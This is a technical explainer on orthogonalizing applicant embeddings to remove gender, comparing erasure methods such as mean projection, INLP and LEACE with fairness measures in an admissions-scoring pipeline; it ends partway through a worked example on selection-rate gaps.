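# Removing protected attributes from applicant embeddings: equal selection rates and their cost to qualified applicants

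## How applicants are scored from embeddings, and what fairness measures compare

Orthogonalization is a technique for removing a protected attribute, such as gender or race, from the numbers that describe an applicant, so that no model can predict the attribute from what remains. A protected attribute is a characteristic that a decision should not, or by law may not, depend on. The numbers form an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of entries that a model computes from a document or an image and that other models take as input. Documents with similar content get similar lists, so software can compare a résumé with a job posting, or with ten thousand other résumés, even where the wording differs.

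*Synapse* (Erol, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes embedding-based methods as the backbone of large-scale retrieval in recruitment. Its system embeds a résumé and about 120,000 job postings, then keeps the 25 postings whose embeddings are closest to the résumé's. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that LinkedIn runs in production for job search and people search. An embedding step selects candidate results, and a small language model reranks the top 250. This is search rather than applicant scoring, but a profile that the embedding step misses never reaches the language model.

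There are fewer public examples in lending and university admissions. *LendNova* (2026) presents a system that predicts credit risk from a language model's representation of raw credit-bureau text, without hand-built variables. Virginia Tech, which received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places in one year, now has an AI model score each applicant essay alongside one human reader (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). According to Virginia Tech (2025), the AI is a large language model whose score is used to confirm the human reader's, and staff make every final decision.

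### One pipeline from documents to decisions

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes a full embedding pipeline for selection. It uses 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Each application included some structured information, such as demographics and test scores, along with a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and a set of short essays. Admissions officers had given every applicant a score between 4 and 20, with most between 10 and 17, and those scores determined who was admitted.

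The researchers extracted the text from the files and embedded each of the four document types separately with text-embedding-3-large, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They kept only the first 250 numbers of each embedding, because 1,112 applications are too few to support many more. Together, the four shortened embeddings give about 1,000 numbers per applicant. The researchers added some of the structured data but left out gender and all other explicit demographic fields, reasoning that a working admissions model probably could not lawfully include them.

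Next comes the scorer, the model that turns an embedding into the score by which applicants are ranked. Isley and colleagues used ridge regression, one of the simplest choices available. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

score = α₀ + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀₀₀r₁₀₀₀

where r₁ to r₁₀₀₀ are the applicant's embedding and the α's are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimize the squared gap between predicted and recorded scores plus a penalty, λ(α₁² + … + α₁₀₀₀²), on large weights. The penalty is essential here. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the data at a time, which is about 1,000 applications for about 1,000 weights. Ordinary regression without a penalty could reproduce nearly every training score, noise included, and would then do badly on anyone new. The remaining tenth served for prediction, and the researchers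 rotated the tenths so that every applicant received a score from a model that had not trained on that applicant. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

In the last step, Isley and colleagues ranked the applicants by predicted score and "admitted" the top 20 percent, roughly 222 people. The rate is hypothetical, though in line with competitive graduate programs, and no real admissions decisions depended on it.

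Pipelines like this one almost always lack a record of each applicant's true quality, so the scorer learns from past human judgments, here the officers' scores. These judgments are called proxy labels because they stand in for true quality during training. In their study, Isley and colleagues treat the officers' scores as the truth and train on copies of those scores, adding a varying artificial advantage for men.

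### Why deleting the gender field is not enough

The scorer in this pipeline never received a gender field. To test whether its inputs still revealed gender, Isley and colleagues fitted a second ridge regression to the same text embeddings to predict applicants' self-reported gender. It reached an AUC of 99.6 percent on applicants it had not trained on.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two women score 15 and 12 on a scale meant to detect women, and two men score 13 and 9. The woman scores higher in three of the four possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 75 percent. Random scores would give an AUC of 50 percent on average. The model's AUC of 99.6 percent means that it ranks a random man above a random woman about four times in a thousand.

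Deleting the gender column from a database leaves gender cues in the applicants' documents. A recommender may write "she", and a résumé may include a first name or list a sorority. Isley and colleagues used language models to edit the text itself. They replaced names with placeholders, and replaced pronouns, titles, kinship terms and gendered organizations with neutral equivalents. A model could still predict gender from embeddings of the edited documents with an AUC of 81.2 percent.

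Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, got much the same result from different material. They worked with FairCVdb, a synthetic set of 24,000 résumé profiles balanced between men and women, and compared nine embedding models. On the original biographies a small neural network identified gender correctly in 96.9 to 99.5 percent of cases, depending on the embedding. Once names, pronouns and titles were gone, it was still right in 74.5 to 80.2 percent. The highest figure in both conditions belonged to text-embedding-3-large, the same model that Isley and colleagues used. (These are accuracies, the share of people classified correctly, and so not directly comparable with an AUC.)

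*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines German résumés written by language models, after anonymization and gender-neutralization. Gender was still strongly recoverable from single words. Recurring examples included *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (goal-oriented), none of which refers to gender. Ethnicity left only weak and unstable traces. How much an embedding reveals therefore depends on the attribute and the documents, so anyone responsible for a system has to measure it in that system.

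Embeddings generally reveal a protected attribute such as gender through many weak cues combined, so no single number in the embedding needs to predict it well. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals very little about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains hundreds of similar cues. If a feature is normally distributed in both groups, with averages 0.12 standard deviations apart, it predicts gender with an AUC of 53 percent, barely better than chance. Adding together a hundred independent features like this gives an AUC of 80 percent, and a thousand give 99.6 percent. The numbers in a real embedding are not independent, so this calculation illustrates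 the effect but does not model the admissions data.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use the term "redundant encodings" for such ways of predicting a protected attribute from other features, and conclude that ignoring the attribute, or "fairness through unawareness", is ineffective. For a linear scorer the reason fits in two lines. Let g be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose that a scorer with access to the gender field would have learned

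score = α·r + c·g

where α·r is the weighted sum over the embedding and c is whatever bonus or deduction the past scores attach to being a woman. If some other weighted sum, β₀ + β·r, comes close to g, then the scorer can do without the field:

score ≈ cβ₀ + (α + cβ)·r

This score is again a weighted sum over the embedding alone, so deleting the gender field has changed little except the weights. Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

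Orthogonalization changes the embedding itself. If β·r no longer carries any information about g, the substitution above fails and the scorer cannot recover gender. Judging whether the resulting selections are fairer requires measures of fairness.

### What the measures compare

Most fairness measures for selection calculate some rate within each group and compare the results. To illustrate them all, suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for 200 places, and we know who is qualified. A scorer ranks the applicants, and the top 200 get in.

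| Rate | Calculation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 200/500 = 40% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 125/500 = 25% | 75/500 = 15% |
| True-positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 110/200 = 55% | 55/100 = 55% |
| False-positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified | 15/300 = 5% | 20/400 = 5% |

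The qualification rate, often called the base rate in the technical literature, describes the applicants, while the other three describe the results of selection.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates. It fails in the table, where the rates are 25 and 15 percent, and would hold if 100 women and 100 men got in. Equal opportunity means equal true-positive rates, so a qualified woman is as likely to get in as a qualified man. It holds in the table, at 55 percent for each. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false-positive rates. It holds in the table too, but would fail if 10 percent of the unqualified men and 5 percent of the unqualified women got in. Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in 2016, largely because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity.

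The first objection to parity is that it concerns only how many people from each group get in. An employer can satisfy it by hiring carefully from one group and carelessly from another, as long as the rates are equal. According to *Classification*, the carelessly chosen group will then perform worse on the job and acquire a bad track record. Some defenders of parity hold that all groups have an equal claim to the places. Parity is also easy to compute from a list of applicants and a list of admissions, whereas equal opportunity depends on knowing who is qualified. In the admissions data, that would mean choosing a cutoff on a 4-to-20 scale and trusting the officers who assigned the scores. *Classification* includes the caveat that equal error rates are worth little if the target reflects past injustice.

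Results from FairCVdb show why one fairness measure is seldom enough. Because the data are synthetic, they include unbiased scores, which Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used to check a scorer trained on gender-biased scores. With text-embedding-3-large and unedited biographies, the scorer's top 100 had one woman for every three men, a parity ratio of 0.33. That ratio alone doesn't show whether the men were better qualified. But of the applicants who belonged in the top 100 by the unbiased scores, the scorer selected 96 percent of the men and 47 percent of the women, a gap in true-positive rates which shows that qualified women were losing places.

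### Where parity and equal opportunity collide

When the groups have different qualification rates, these measures conflict. In the example above, a perfect selector with 300 places would admit every qualified applicant and nobody else, taking 40 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men. Equal opportunity holds because everyone qualified gets in, but demographic parity fails because women are admitted at twice the rate of men. Hardt and colleagues' second objection to demographic parity is that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is correlated with the group.

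The same conflict appears in any imperfect selection, through an identity that links the four rates in each group:

selection rate = qualification rate × true-positive rate + (1 − qualification rate) × false-positive rate

For the women in the table, the selection rate is 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.25. If both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, and qualified applicants are more likely to be selected than unqualified ones, then the group with more qualified applicants must have the higher selection rate. The textbook chapter proves more generally that, with a yes-or-no outcome and unequal qualification rates, demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold unless selection is independent of qualification.

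Equal opportunity can be compatible with equal selection rates even when the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, because it doesn't limit false-positive rates. If 200 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men are qualified, an institution could admit 80 qualified and 20 unqualified women, and 40 qualified and 60 unqualified men. Both groups then have a selection rate of 20 percent and a true-positive rate of 40 percent. But the institution admits 15 percent of the unqualified men and about 7 percent of the unqualified women, which few institutions would choose to do.

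An institution that orthogonalizes its embeddings fits a scorer to the changed embeddings and admits the highest-scoring applicants. It doesn't choose among these fairness measures directly, and the resulting rates depend on what information the embeddings have lost. Gender may have affected the scores only through prejudice, or it may also have been correlated with real differences in what applicants had studied or done. The question is how removing it affects qualified applicants in each group.

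## Removing the protected attribute: methods and choices

Most methods for removing gender from an embedding start by computing the mean embedding of the women and the mean embedding of the men, then subtracting one from the other. The result points in the direction in which the groups differ on average, and the simplest method removes the component along that direction from every applicant's embedding.

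How much group information is removed depends on the standard used. Isley and colleagues define orthogonalization as full independence, the stricter standard. The embedding then has the same distribution in every group, so no model can predict the attribute from it. They add that in practice orthogonalization may remove only some of the group information. Linear erasure is a weaker standard and much easier to meet. It guarantees only that every group has the same average embedding. Linear models such as ridge regression then cannot predict the attribute, but other models might.

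### Subtracting the difference in averages

The idea comes from work on word embeddings, which assign a list of numbers to each word instead of each document. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings trained on Google News articles, where simple arithmetic produced the analogy in their title. They took ten pairs such as she–he and woman–man, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction, g, accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they then removed the part of the embedding w that lies along g:

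w − (w·g)g

Because g has length one, the weighted sum w·g measures how far w extends in that direction, and the subtraction sets it to zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues then placed neutral words at equal distances from both members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". This step also erases useful distinctions, since only "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, so they proposed a softer variant with adjustable strength.

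Applicants don't come in matched pairs, but they do come in groups. The mean projection of Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, uses the difference between the group means, d = (women's mean) − (men's mean). Dividing d by its own length gives a direction v of length one, and each applicant's embedding x becomes

x − (x·v)v

The same subtraction applies to the group means, so the new difference between them is d − (d·v)v. Because d points along v, this difference is zero, and the two groups now have the same average embedding.

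Linear erasure aims to ensure that a linear model can predict the protected attribute no better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that this holds if and only if all groups have the same mean embedding. Equal means are sufficient because common measures of prediction error are convex, so replacing the predictions within a group with their average never raises the group's average error. When the model is linear and the mean embeddings are equal, these averages are the same for every group, so a constant guess does at least as well as the model. Equal means also ensure that every linear scorer gives women and men the same average score, but not necessarily the same selection rate.

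Mean projection can work poorly when a few unusual applicants pull a group's mean away from where most of the group lies. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that uses a multidimensional median, and they prove that it is close to the best possible single projection in the worst case. Computing that median takes too long for embeddings with hundreds of entries, so they recommend the mean.

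### Two applicants with equal experience

An example with a two-number embedding shows how the projection affects individuals. The first number measures gendered wording, with positive values for wording typical of women's applications, and the second measures quantitative experience. Women average (1, 0.25) and men average (−1, −0.25), so the women in this pool have somewhat more quantitative experience.

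The difference between the means is (2, 0.5), and scaling it to length one gives v = (0.97, 0.24). This direction is mostly wording, but it includes some experience because the groups also differ in experience. For example, suppose a woman and a man both have experience 2 and wording typical of their gender.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Extent along v | 1.46 | −0.49 |
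| After mean projection | (−0.41, 1.65) | (−0.53, 2.12) |

The woman and the man had equal figures for experience before the projection, which lowered hers by 0.35 and raised his by 0.12.

One might hope that a new scorer, fitted to the projected embeddings, would correct this. It can't. After the projection every applicant lies on a single line, where wording equals minus a quarter of experience, so only one number per person is left. Up to a constant factor, that number is

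q = original experience − ¼ × original wording

which is 1.75 for the woman and 2.25 for the man. Any linear scorer on the projected embeddings has the form a + b·q. If it rewards experience at all, b is positive and the man ranks higher, whatever labels the scorer trained on.

For an applicant whose wording is typical of their gender, q is experience minus the average experience of that gender, which gives 2 − 0.25 for the woman and 2 + 0.25 for the man. The projection has in effect replaced experience with experience relative to others of the same gender, but it does this through wording, because it never receives the applicant's gender. A woman with experience 2 whose documents contain no gendered wording, at (0, 2), keeps q = 2 and loses nothing relative to a man with the same documents.

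### Repeated projection and adversaries

Before mean projection, the usual method was iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced. It learns the directions by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.
2. Project every embedding onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where its weighted sum is zero, so that this classifier becomes useless.
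3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

Repeated projection is necessary because a classifier's direction generally differs from the difference in means. Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines, which draw the boundary through the widest gap between two groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that the applicants nearest the boundary determine that direction, and the rest may hardly matter. Projecting out that direction leaves the group averages different, so the next classifier finds another usable direction. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings. Haghighatkhah and colleagues say 10 to 15 are usually needed, compared with one for mean projection.

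Each extra round of INLP also removes information unrelated to gender. INLP did better than mean projection on a few of the tests that Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated, including a word similarity test. But they got the same improvements by adding random projections after the mean projection, so the later rounds of INLP apparently did little that was specific to gender.

Adversarial methods remove the attribute during training. An adversary model learns to predict gender from the embedding, while training adjusts the encoder, the model that produces the embedding, to increase the adversary's error and still succeed at the main task. RLACE, a 2022 method, restricts the adversary to a linear model and the change to the embedding to a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues describe adversarial methods in general as notoriously hard to train. They cite experiments by Elazar and Goldberg in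 which the attribute seemed hidden, but a newly trained classifier of the same design could often still extract it. An institution that buys its embeddings from a vendor, as in the admissions study, also can't train the encoder this way because it can't retrain the vendor's model.

### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves linear erasure in one step, like mean projection, but changes the embeddings less. Its formula is

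r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

where m is the average embedding of all applicants. Reading from right to left, the formula first subtracts m and multiplies by W, which "whitens" the data: it rescales and mixes the entries so that each has variance one and none correlates with another. P then picks out the part of the whitened embedding that lies in the direction associated with gender. W⁺ undoes the whitening, which puts this part back into the original units, and the formula subtracts it from x.

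With two groups, the formula becomes simple enough to compare with mean projection. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

mean projection: x − d · (dᵀx) / (dᵀd)

LEACE: x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Mean projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of d, the difference between the groups' mean embeddings, from each applicant's embedding, but they compute the multiple differently. Mean projection weights each entry of the embedding by the gap between the groups' means for that entry. LEACE also accounts for the entry's noise and its correlation with other entries, as a good statistical test for gender would.

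LEACE is an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection moves each point along d onto the surface perpendicular to d, while LEACE moves points along d onto a tilted surface. The shortest path from a point to a given surface is always perpendicular, but linear erasure does not require a particular surface. Belrose and colleagues show that equal means require only that the projection send d to zero, which leaves the choice of surface open. LEACE uses the surface that lies closest to the applicants as a whole.

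Whitening the data locates that surface. In whitened data, two quantities are uncorrelated exactly when their directions are perpendicular, so a perpendicular projection there gives the best approximation to the original that has no correlation with gender. Belrose and colleagues prove that the result minimizes the average squared change under every distance that comes from an inner product, including the usual Euclidean distance.

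In the two-number example, suppose that the groups are the same size and that, within each gender, wording and experience are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. Wording is then a far more reliable sign of gender than experience. LEACE weights wording 16 times as heavily as experience when computing how far to move an applicant, compared with 4 times for mean projection. It moves the woman to (−0.11, 1.72) and the man to (−0.14, 2.22). The average squared change over all applicants is 1.32, slightly less than the 1.36 for mean projection, but the woman's q is still 1.75 and the man's is still 2.25.

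### Different erasers, identical predictions

The two erasers agree on q because they remove the same direction. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) consider the general case of any two projections that send the same directions to zero but place the points on different surfaces. If one fits a linear or logistic regression to each set of erased embeddings, both regressions make exactly the same predictions for everyone, provided that the weights are not penalized and the best fit is unique. This is because an invertible linear map converts one set of erased embeddings into the other, so any weights for the first set have corresponding weights for the second that give the same scores.

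Holstege and colleagues propose an eraser of their own, SPLINCE (SPLICE in the June 2025 version of the paper). Like LEACE it sends the gender direction to zero, but it also leaves the covariance between the embeddings and a chosen outcome exactly as it was:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Here Σ_xz is the covariance of the embeddings with the protected attribute, and Σ_xy is their covariance with the outcome. The method uses any remaining freedom to change the embeddings as little as possible. In an admissions pipeline, the outcome would be the officers' past scores, so the method preserves whatever predicted those scores, good or bad. By the theorem, the method makes no difference once someone refits an unpenalized scorer. It also cannot help the woman in the two-number example, because these projections all leave only q.

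The choice of surface matters in two common situations. The first is when the scorer is trained with a penalty on large weights, because the penalty depends on the scale at which the useful information appears in the embedding. The admissions scorer is a ridge regression, which has such a penalty, so LEACE, mean projection and SPLINCE can produce different rankings. The second is when the scorer is frozen, meaning it keeps its old weights and receives the erased embeddings as input.

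### Erasers for nonlinear models

After linear erasure, women and men can have the same average embedding and still differ in ways that reveal gender. Suppose some entry is always −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men, with each sign equally likely. Both averages are zero, so a linear model learns nothing from the entry, but its square is always 4 for women and 1 for men. Similarly, after 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender from 85.0 percent of the word embeddings that Ravfogel and colleagues tested. An institution whose scorer is a neural network therefore can't rely on linear erasure.

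One response is to keep the INLP loop but replace the linear classifier with a neural network. *Shielded Representations* (2023) does this and projects each embedding along the gradient of the network's output, the direction in which the gender prediction changes fastest at that point. This direction can differ between applicants.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a single projection that makes the groups' entire distributions match. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the mismatch by comparing how similar applicants are within groups and across groups. With the similarity function they use, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. The matching doesn't directly enforce equal averages, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first. Applied to online biographies embedded with BERT, an older language model, LEOPARD kept 150 of 768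 dimensions. A neural network's accuracy at identifying gender then fell from 99.4 percent to 55.9 percent. Always guessing the larger group would be right 53.5 percent of the time. LEOPARD removed more than 600 dimensions, compared with LEACE's one, and useful information was lost with them.

The newest methods transform the embeddings nonlinearly. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) reshapes each group separately until all groups follow roughly the same bell-shaped distribution. The procedure rotates the embeddings, replaces each entry with its percentile within the applicant's own group, converts that percentile to a position on the normal curve, and repeats. A woman at the 90th percentile of women on some entry therefore gets the same value as a man at the 90th percentile of men. This extends the within-group comparison from the two-number example to the whole distribution.

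Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder network that turns the embedding x into a new embedding z, and a decoder network that tries to rebuild x from z and the person's gender. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on any statistical dependence between z and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, z only has to contain the rest of the information in x. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and z is fully independent of gender, then z retains as much of the original information as any independent representation can.

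Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that everything else about a person is independent of gender. This assumption fails in the two-number example, where women have more experience on average. No method could fix this, because an embedding that preserves experience exactly will reveal something about gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report a simulation in which small departures from the assumption did little damage. But these departures matter for selection because they include every real difference in qualifications between men and women.

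KINDER, from the 2026 paper of the same name by Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, is closer to mean projection. It passes the embedding through a large number of random cosine functions, then removes the differences between group means in the outputs. A difference in spread between women and men in the original embedding shows up as a difference in the average outputs, so an ordinary projection can remove it. The guarantee covers differences that the chosen functions capture. The claim that KINDER protects against every downstream model depends on a further assumption about how group membership alters the embedding.

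These methods add protection against scorers that linear erasure can't handle. They also bring whole distributions closer together, which affects selection rates more directly than equalizing averages does. None of them guarantees the result in a trained system. The theorem of Simai and colleagues describes an ideal that training may not reach, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no procedure can block every nonlinear model without damaging the embedding, unless it draws on detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

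### Which data to fit on

Every eraser described so far needs a sample of people whose protected attribute is recorded. The eraser removes whatever distinguishes the groups in that sample, which may not be what distinguishes them among next year's applicants, so the natural choice is a past pool of applicants to the same program.

The sample also has to be large. A hypothetical sample might have 500 women and 500 men, with embeddings of 1,000 uncorrelated, equally variable entries and a true difference in means big enough to predict gender with an AUC of 99.6 percent. The random errors in the 1,000 estimated averages add up, so the estimated direction would be off by about 28 degrees. Mean projection would make the averages in the sample exactly equal, but a linear model given the remaining direction could still predict the gender of new applicants with an AUC of about 89 percent. With 10,000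 women and 10,000 men, that AUC falls to about 62 percent. The entries of real embeddings are strongly correlated, so the actual error could be quite different, and anyone using an eraser should test it on applicants outside the fitting sample.

Erasing an attribute across a whole sample may leave it predictable within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear classifier may fail to predict gender across all professions but still predict it among nurses. Their refined method trains each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. An admissions version would train each classifier on applicants with similar past scores, as a first step toward conditional erasure.

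Another option is to fit d on edited documents. To measure bias, Isley and colleagues used language models to make a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application. They did not use these versions for erasure, but the average difference between the two versions' embeddings could serve as d, much as the she–he pairs did for words. If editing changed only the first number in the example, d would be (2, 0), and erasing it would move both applicants to (0, 2), preserving their equal experience. The groups' average experience would still differ, so this would not achieve linear erasure.

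### How many directions to remove

Equalizing the averages of k groups requires removing k − 1 directions. An institution that wants to remove gender (two categories) and race (five categories) therefore has to remove 1 + 4 = 5 directions. This equalizes the averages of women and men and the averages of the five racial groups, but the average for Black women may still differ from the average for white women or Black men. Equalizing all ten combinations of gender and race requires removing nine directions, and each combination needs enough people for a reliable average. Mogharabin and colleagues designed KINDER partly for such intersecting groups.

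Removing more dimensions than necessary discards information. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 grammatical categories from BERT's embeddings, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by guessing.

The same arithmetic applies to an application made up of several documents. In the admissions pipeline, erasing gender from the joined list of four embeddings removes one direction. Erasing it from each embedding separately removes four and has no added benefit for a linear scorer that sees all the parts together. Test scores and other structured fields belong in the list too, because the groups' averages will still differ if those fields enter the scorer unchanged.

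With LEOPARD, the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest first setting a limit on how well gender can be predicted, then keeping as many dimensions as that limit allows.

### Whether to refit the scorer

Ravfogel and colleagues recommend refitting the final layer of a model after erasure, since the old weights may depend on directions that erasure removed. This is the obvious choice for someone starting from past scores, but an institution that bought its scorer or has lost the training data may have to keep the old weights. If the scorer is linear and frozen, erasing the attribute from the embeddings has the same effect on scores as editing the weights. Mean projection is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − (w·v)v.

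Refitting the scorer after removing the attribute can undo much of the gain in fairness. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. With the old weights, the typical gap in true-positive rates between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting brought it back up to 0.158 and raised accuracy only from 77.3 to 78.1 percent. The gap probably widened because gender differences remained within professions, where the new weights could pick them up. Fairness therefore has to be measured on the scorer that will be used.

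### Whether each new applicant must state their gender

Mean projection, INLP and LEACE use recorded gender only to fit the eraser. The same formula then applies to every new embedding, so nobody needs to know the new applicants' gender. An older approach from statistics, used in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019), regresses each feature on the protected attributes and keeps the residual, the part that the attributes don't explain. With gender as the only attribute, this means subtracting the average for the applicant's gender from each feature, so the institution needs to know the gender of everyone it scores.

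In the two-number example, the woman at (1, 2) becomes (0, 1.75) and the man at (−1, 2) becomes (0, 2.25). Their experience figures now equal their values of q, so residuals lead to the same unequal comparison. With residuals, however, gender itself sets the adjustment. Mean projection leaves a woman with neutral wording equal to a man with the same documents, but residuals lower her experience figure by 0.25, as they do for every woman, and raise his by 0.25. Using each person's gender explicitly also raises legal questions that the projections may avoid.

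He and colleagues include a setting, λ, for partial removal. It moves each residual partway back to the original value, with λ = 0 for full removal and λ = 1 for none. At λ = 0.5, the woman's experience would be 1.875 and the man's 2.125.

| Method | What it equalizes across groups | Gender needed for each new applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, LEACE, SPLINCE | Average embedding | No |
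| INLP | Average embedding, approximately | No |
| Regression residuals | Average embedding | Yes |
| KINDER | Averages of many nonlinear features | No |
| LEOPARD | Whole distribution, approximately | No |
| Encoder of Simai and colleagues | Whole distribution, approximately | No |
| MUtE | Whole distribution, approximately | No, but it predicts gender from the embedding |

MUtE must choose which group's transformation to apply to a new applicant, so it predicts the applicant's group from the original embedding. If the prediction is wrong, the applicant receives the wrong adjustment, and Saillenfest shows that these errors keep the groups from ever matching exactly.

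Residuals have a further limit when the scorer outputs a probability, because the S-shaped curve that turns a linear score into a probability brings back some of the dependence on the protected attribute. In *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-linearities*, Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly patients' age influenced a model's predictions of fluid around the lungs from embeddings of chest X-rays. The coefficient for age was 2.237 before correction and 0.453 after ordinary residual orthogonalization. Their generalized correction reduced it to −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The curve doesn't change the order of applicants, so an admissions office that takes the top fifth of a ranking can ignore it, but it does affect a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities of default.

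## Checking whether removal has equalized selection rates

An eraser equalizes selection rates for any scorer and any cutoff if it makes the embeddings fully independent of the protected attribute. Linear erasure equalizes only average scores, so selection rates can still differ.

### Full independence equalizes every decision

Suppose the embedding has the same distribution among women as among men. An admissions rule maps each embedding to either admission or rejection. Let A be the set of embeddings that lead to admission.

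1. Under full independence, a randomly chosen woman's embedding is as likely to fall in A as a randomly chosen man's, whatever A is.
2. An embedding in A means admission, so women and men have the same selection rate, s, which is also the rate for the whole pool.
3. If women make up a share w of all applicants, then admitted women make up w × s of the pool and admitted applicants make up s. Women's share of those admitted is therefore ws/s = w.

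Isley and colleagues state as a lemma that Pr(G = g | d(R) = 1) = Pr(G = g), where R is the embedding, G the group and d the decision. This means each group's expected share of the places equals its share of the applicants. If 600 women and 400 men apply for 200 places, women get 120 places and men 80 on average, though chance would typically move these numbers by about six in any one year.

The proof doesn't use qualifications or training labels. Selection rates are equal whether the scorer is a ridge regression or a neural network, whether or not the officers who supplied the labels were fair, and whether or not women are twice as likely as men to be qualified. The proof does require the decision to use only the embedding and the same cutoff for everyone. A university that fills each department separately also uses the applicant's choice of department, which may come from outside the embedding.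 It can then admit women and men to economics at different rates even if the embedding is independent of gender across the whole pool.

When embeddings are nearly independent of gender, selection rates are nearly equal. We can bound the gap by using the decision itself to guess gender. Suppose there are as many women as men, and the rule admits 25 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women. Guessing that everyone admitted is a man and everyone rejected is a woman is right for 25 percent of the men and 85 percent of the women, or 55 percent overall. In general, this guess is right 50 percent of the time plus half the gap in selection rates. So if no model can identify gender from the embeddings with more than 55 percent accuracy, no decision based on them can have a gap of more than 10 points. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove a version of this result for linear models and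 yes-or-no decisions in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*.

This bound supports Isley and colleagues' remark that even approximate independence can shift selection substantially toward demographic parity. They left orthogonalized models out of their experiments because of the theoretical drawbacks, so the admissions data don't show how close a real eraser would come to parity.

The bound is much less useful for a very selective program, because it limits the difference between the selection rates, not their ratio. If a program admits 2 percent of a pool with equal numbers of women and men, the gap is largest when every place goes to one group, and even then it is only 4 points, so a bound of 10 points excludes no possible outcome.

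### Equal average scores, unequal selection rates

Among the conditions equivalent to linear erasure, *LEACE* lists that "every linear classifier evaluated on X exhibits statistical parity". Statistical parity is a common synonym for demographic parity, so a reader could easily take this as a promise of equal selection rates. The formal definition is more general. A function f has statistical parity if its average value is the same in every group:

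E[f(X) | Z = z] = E[f(X)] for every group z

If f is the decision, coded 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, its average is the selection rate, and the definition amounts to demographic parity. But the theorem covers only linear functions, such as the score α₀ + α·r. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so groups with the same average embedding have the same average score. Applying a cutoff makes the decision a step function of the score, which is not linear, so the theorem does not cover it. Linear erasure therefore guarantees mean-score parity but not demographic parity.

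Two groups can have the same average score but very different selection rates. Suppose 500 women all score 0, while 100 men score 4 and 400 men score −1. Both groups average 0, but if there are 100 places, men get all of them.

Real scores usually differ less dramatically. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1.0 for women and 1.2 for men. With equal numbers of women and men, the cutoff t that admits the top 20 percent solves

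½[1 − Φ(t)] + ½[1 − Φ(t/1.2)] = 0.20

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The solution is t = 0.92, and other cutoffs follow in the same way.

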